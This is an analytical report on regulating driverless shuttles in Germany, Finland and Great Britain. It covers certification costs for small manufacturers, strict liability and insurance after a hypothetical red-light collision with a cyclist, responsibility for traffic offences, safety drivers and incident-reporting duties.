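Small shuttle makers reasonably complain about fixed costs. If a management system, audits and tests cost 500,000 euros, they add 25,000 euros to each vehicle when spread over 20 shuttles, but about 330 euros when spread over the 1,500 vehicles that EU small-series rules allow in a year. The company must also renew its certificate every three years and monitor old vehicles long after it stops selling them.

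The European Commission acknowledges in its recitals that rules written for large series can place a disproportionate burden on small ones, which is why it allowed ordinary small-series manufacturers more time. The recitals do not explain why driverless vehicles get no relief from the security rules. The likely reason is that they have no driver who could correct a dangerous command, however few the manufacturer sells.

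A small fleet limits the total damage an attacker could do, and a slow shuttle is less dangerous than a fast one. These are good reasons to ask for less evidence from a two-vehicle project, as Britain does in its operator assessment. They are weaker reasons for a full exemption, since the passengers on those two vehicles face the same risk as anyone else. Regulation 155 already allows some flexibility by requiring "proportionate" protective measures, although the manufacturer must still complete the whole risk assessment.

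There is little evidence that these rules have delayed or blocked a pilot in the three cities. Bitkom complained in February 2026 that the move from trials to regular operation was stalling in Germany, but the changes it seeks to area approval and technical supervision would not alter the security requirements. Security approval cannot explain StreetCAV's delays either, because its trials did not require that approval.

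The pilots are also a poor test of the complaint, because trial rules spare developers most of the cost. According to Miettinen and colleagues, Finland had issued about 35 permits for automated driving trials to some 13 organisations by March 2024. None of those organisations needed a Regulation 155 certificate to use test plates. Manufacturers bear the full cost when they seek type approval, after the pilot has ended and often after the grant has run out.

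## Liability, traffic offences and incident reporting

Suppose an approved and secure shuttle is driving itself to its first stop, with nobody aboard, when it runs a red light and breaks the leg of a cyclist who had a green one. The operator has every permission it needs, the shuttle is insured, and nobody in the control room gave it an instruction. The cyclist needs compensation, and whoever pays will want to recover the money from whoever caused the fault. The police also have to deal with a traffic offence, and it is not obvious who committed it.

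### Who pays the cyclist

In Hamburg the cyclist would claim against the keeper, the company that runs the shuttle. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, Gesetze im Internet) makes the keeper liable for injury and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Only force majeure excludes this strict liability. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a technical defect or automation error does not normally count as force majeure, because it is part of the ordinary risk of running a vehicle.

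The cyclist can also claim directly from the keeper's compulsory liability insurer. If the cyclist was partly to blame, for example by riding without lights, the award may be lower.

For automated driving, strict liability is limited to 10 million euros for all deaths and injuries in one accident and 2 million for damage to property, twice the limits for other driving. If a paid service injures more than eight of its own passengers, the limit for deaths and injuries rises by 600,000 euros for each injured passenger beyond the eighth. For a full HOLON urban with 15 injured passengers, it would be 14.2 million euros. If the claims exceed the limit, each victim receives proportionally less. These limits do not apply to claims under the general law of negligence, but there the victim has to prove fault.

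Strict liability does not normally cover a vehicle that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground, but parliament made an exception for driverless vehicles in autonomous operation. Without this exception, victims of slow shuttles would have had weaker claims than victims of faster ones.

In Helsinki, the cyclist would claim from the shuttle's compulsory motor insurance. Under Finland's Motor Liability Insurance Act of 2016, the insurer compensates people injured by a vehicle in traffic whether or not anyone was at fault. The cyclist therefore would not have to wait for a court to decide who counted as the shuttle's driver. Ordinary carelessness by the cyclist would not reduce the compensation for the injury, but gross negligence could.

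In Great Britain, section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer directly liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. A cyclist injured in an accident with a driverless shuttle, for example, has to show that the shuttle at least partly caused the accident, but not that any person or company was careless. The policy cannot exclude the cyclist's claim. The Act sets no limit on compensation for injury, but the ordinary limit for compulsory insurance applies to property damage.

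Section 2 covers only vehicles that the government has listed as self-driving, so the 2026 pilot scheme includes listing. The Department for Transport also wants to see an insurance policy that specifies the pilot's use and duration and covers this liability. General motor law exempts some public bodies from insuring their vehicles. If one ran an uninsured automated vehicle, the vehicle's owner would be liable instead of an insurer.

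### Recovering the money

After settling the cyclist's claim, a German insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if defective software caused the shuttle to run the light. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that these recovery claims are often slow and frequently fail, because the systems are complex and claimants have limited access to the data.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive should help claimants. Lawyers had long disputed whether the old directive covered software, and the new one expressly defines software as a product. It also eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. In May, Germany's implementing law was still a ministry draft. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after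 the December deadline, so they will not cover a shuttle already in service by then.

Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act lets third parties request stored driving data from the vehicle's keeper if they need it to make, settle or defend a claim after an accident. But the ordinance on driverless operation (AFGBV), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, reserves the same data for the authorities. An act ranks above an ordinance, so the right to request the data should prevail, although doubts about insurers' access could still delay a settlement.

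The data also may not show whether the shuttle's software had recognised the red light, which is the main question. The mandatory list does not include camera images, so the data might show only that the shuttle never braked.

The technical supervisor is unlikely to be held liable in this example. German law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously, and a claimant has to prove that the supervisor negligently breached a duty. The case would be different if the signal had been stuck on red, the shuttle had proposed crossing, and the supervisor had approved without checking the data. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

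In Finland, the motor insurer can generally recover from the driver only for serious misconduct, such as intentional harm or gross negligence. A control-room employee who looked away for a moment would therefore probably not have to reimburse the insurer for the cyclist's compensation. The insurer may have a claim against the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective. The new directive also applies in Finland.

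British law sets out the insurer's claim more explicitly. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the cyclist's compensation, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer must still show that the manufacturer, software developer or operator was liable. If it recovers more than it paid, it pays the cyclist the difference.

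If the operator had failed to install a software update that it knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, the Act would still require the insurer to pay the cyclist. The insurer could then recover the money from the operator as far as the policy allowed. Postponing such updates to keep buses running is therefore a financial risk for the operator as well as a safety risk.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages expect the cost of accidents to move gradually from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers. That is plausible for large carmakers. A small shuttle company may be unable to pay a large claim, so operators should check the manufacturer's own insurance before signing a contract.

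### Who answers for the red light

A company can be liable for compensation without any finding of fault, but fines and prosecutions usually require an offender, and traffic law has nearly always treated the driver as the offender.

The technical supervisor of a driverless shuttle in Hamburg does not take on the driver's role. In a paper for a national conference on traffic law, the German motoring club ACE (2023) asked who would be responsible for offences, or even crimes, committed by autonomous vehicles. The Road Traffic Act provides no simple answer. It requires the vehicle to be able to obey the traffic rules by itself, but it does not transfer to the keeper the fine a driver would receive for running a red light.

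The authorities can still punish people for their own failures. Anyone who breaks a rule in the AFGBV faces a fine of up to 2,000 euros if the ordinance lists that breach as an offence. A prosecutor could also investigate an individual, such as a mechanic who skipped a brake check or a supervisor who approved a dangerous manoeuvre, for negligently causing the injury. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so if a fault emerged from the work of many programmers, there may be nobody to convict. The KBA's power to suspend the operating permit is a far greater threat to the company than a fine, because a suspension stops every vehicle of that model.

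If a shuttle runs a red light in Finland, its driver, who may be in a control room, could face a penalty and, if negligent, prosecution for endangering traffic. This is hard to justify when the software made the mistake and the employee had only a second or two to notice.

The transport ministry wants to change this. *Regulating the deployment of automated vehicles in Finland* calls the present system of sanctions "centuries-old" and proposes penalising the organisation behind the ADS, the "automated driving provider", instead of individuals. In the example, the provider would be penalised for the red light rather than the control-room employee.

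Employees' protection would depend on what they were doing. The proposals would still count anyone who watches the vehicle in order to intervene immediately as its driver. An employee who follows one shuttle on a screen with a hand near the stop button might be personally responsible, while a colleague who only answers the shuttle's requests would not. Operators would have a strong reason to write job descriptions carefully, and investigators would have to check what staff actually did.

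The ministry acknowledged in 2024 that the new sanctions would need much more preparation. One difficulty is setting the penalty, because Finnish courts base fines for more serious traffic offences on the offender's income, a method that does not transfer easily to a company. A small fixed fine would hardly affect a large operator, but a penalty based on turnover could be out of proportion to one missed signal.

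Great Britain has passed a law on this question but has not yet brought the relevant parts into force. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will create two responsible bodies for a vehicle like the shuttle:

- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company, often the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how the vehicle drives.
- **The licensed no-user-in-charge operator** oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle could take over. It must detect problems and respond to them.

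If the software misread the signal, regulators would investigate the self-driving entity first. They would also investigate the operator if the control room had ignored a warning about a faulty camera. Regulators will be able to order improvements, impose financial penalties, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also creates new criminal offences, rather than simply convicting the company of running a red light. These include giving regulators false safety information or withholding it, with heavier penalties if death or serious injury follows. Senior managers can be prosecuted too.

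Until late 2027, a shuttle in the 2026 pilot scheme will operate without these bodies. The 2018 Act deals with compensation, so it does not determine who committed a traffic offence. The government's main tool is its power to revoke the vehicle special order (VSO). Health and safety law also applies to companies, but using it for a single red-light offence is cumbersome.

### The same collision with a safety driver on board

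In another hypothetical case, the shuttle has a safety driver, as in the pilots that Hamburg and Milton Keynes ran in 2026. The software makes the same mistake, and the driver does not brake in time.

In Germany the keeper remains strictly liable, but the cyclist can also claim against the driver. The law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves that they took proper care. A person who switches on an automated function still counts as the driver. That person may turn their attention away from the road if the function is approved, but a test permit requires permanent monitoring, so a safety driver cannot rely on this permission as a defence.

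If the function on test is legally "autonomous", the person on site is formally a technical supervisor, whose fault the claimant has to prove. The developer's classification of the software could therefore put the same employee, in the same seat, in a better legal position. If the employee takes the wheel, they are driving, and the presumption of fault should apply.

The limits on compensation are similarly unclear for test vehicles. The provision that doubles the limits refers to functions covered by sections 1a and 1e of the Road Traffic Act, and the KBA can exempt a test vehicle from both sections. After a very serious accident, a court might have to decide whether the keeper's limit for injuries was 5 million or 10 million euros.

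In Finland, very little changes for the cyclist, because motor insurance still pays without proof of fault. However, the person responsible for running the red light is easier to identify.

The change is greatest in Britain. A vehicle that needs monitoring is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act, so section 2 does not apply. As after an ordinary collision, the cyclist has to prove that the safety driver or the company was negligent, and the vehicle's normal insurance covers the claim. Running a red light is strong evidence of negligence, so this cyclist would probably succeed. A passenger who fell when the shuttle braked for no visible reason would find negligence harder to prove. The safety driver can also be prosecuted for the red light.

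Safety drivers may therefore be held responsible for errors they could hardly have prevented. At 24 km/h, a shuttle travels ten metres in 1.5 seconds, which is about as long as an alert person might need to realise that the shuttle will not stop and to reach for the control. Good data recording protects safety drivers as well as victims, because it can show how much time the driver had to react.

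### Who has to report the collision

| | Main duty | Recipient | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Store data on accidents and near misses, and supply it on request | KBA and the authority for the operating area | No general duty to publish, but the KBA may share non-personal data with researchers and public bodies |
| Finland | Report on the trial within three months of its end, or yearly if it continues | Traficom | Trial results, without business secrets |
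| British pilot scheme of 2026 | Notice within 24 hours of learning of the occurrence, and a report within 30 days | VCA and DVSA | Non-personal data, if the department decides that publication is in the public interest |

The British rules are the most precise. The VSO lists the events the company must report, including collisions and traffic infractions, so the company would have to report the red light even if the shuttle had missed the cyclist. It must also send periodic reports at intervals the department sets for each pilot. The company has longer to give first notice of a cyberattack.

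If the service has a passenger permit, the permit holder must also report critical incidents within 24 hours, including collisions, fires, injuries that need medical attention, and dangerous events that could easily have caused harm. It must report non-critical incidents without unreasonable delay. The Department for Transport classes a vehicle's failure to reach a minimal risk condition as non-critical, which is surprising because a shuttle that cannot stop safely has no remaining safeguard. The VSO can correct this by setting a 24-hour deadline for reporting these failures.

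After any reported incident, the company should give VCA and DVSA all relevant data and help the police understand it. Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, specialist inspectors will also be able to investigate incidents. They will look for causes rather than assign blame, which should make it easier for staff to speak openly.

Germany relies more on stored data than on prompt incident reports. The AFGBV's sections on keepers and technical supervisors set no deadline for telling the KBA about a collision, though the KBA could require notice within 24 hours as a condition of a permit. The KBA may pass non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public authorities for accident research, but newspapers and passenger groups have no such access.

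The Finnish report is more open but can arrive late. If a shuttle injured someone in the first week of a six-month trial, the report might not be due until almost nine months later. Traficom can still suspend a dangerous trial before then.

### Collisions in the three cities' pilots

None of these duties gives the public a complete list of collisions in Hamburg, Helsinki and Milton Keynes. The British 24-hour rule did not cover the Milton Keynes shuttles, because they carried safety drivers. Helsinki's shuttle trials between 2016 and 2020 predated Finland's present reporting rules. In Hamburg, the keepers supply their test data to the KBA, not to the public.

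The operators' publications cannot replace an official record. Hochbahn reported HEAT's passenger numbers and the main reason for manual interventions, neither of which shows whether anyone was injured. The two published accounts of rides in Milton Keynes cover only a few trips. A project also has little reason to publicise a minor collision, so a pilot may have had accidents that these sources do not mention. A city that pays for a pilot can close this gap by requiring the operator to publish every collision, with the distance driven and any official finding.
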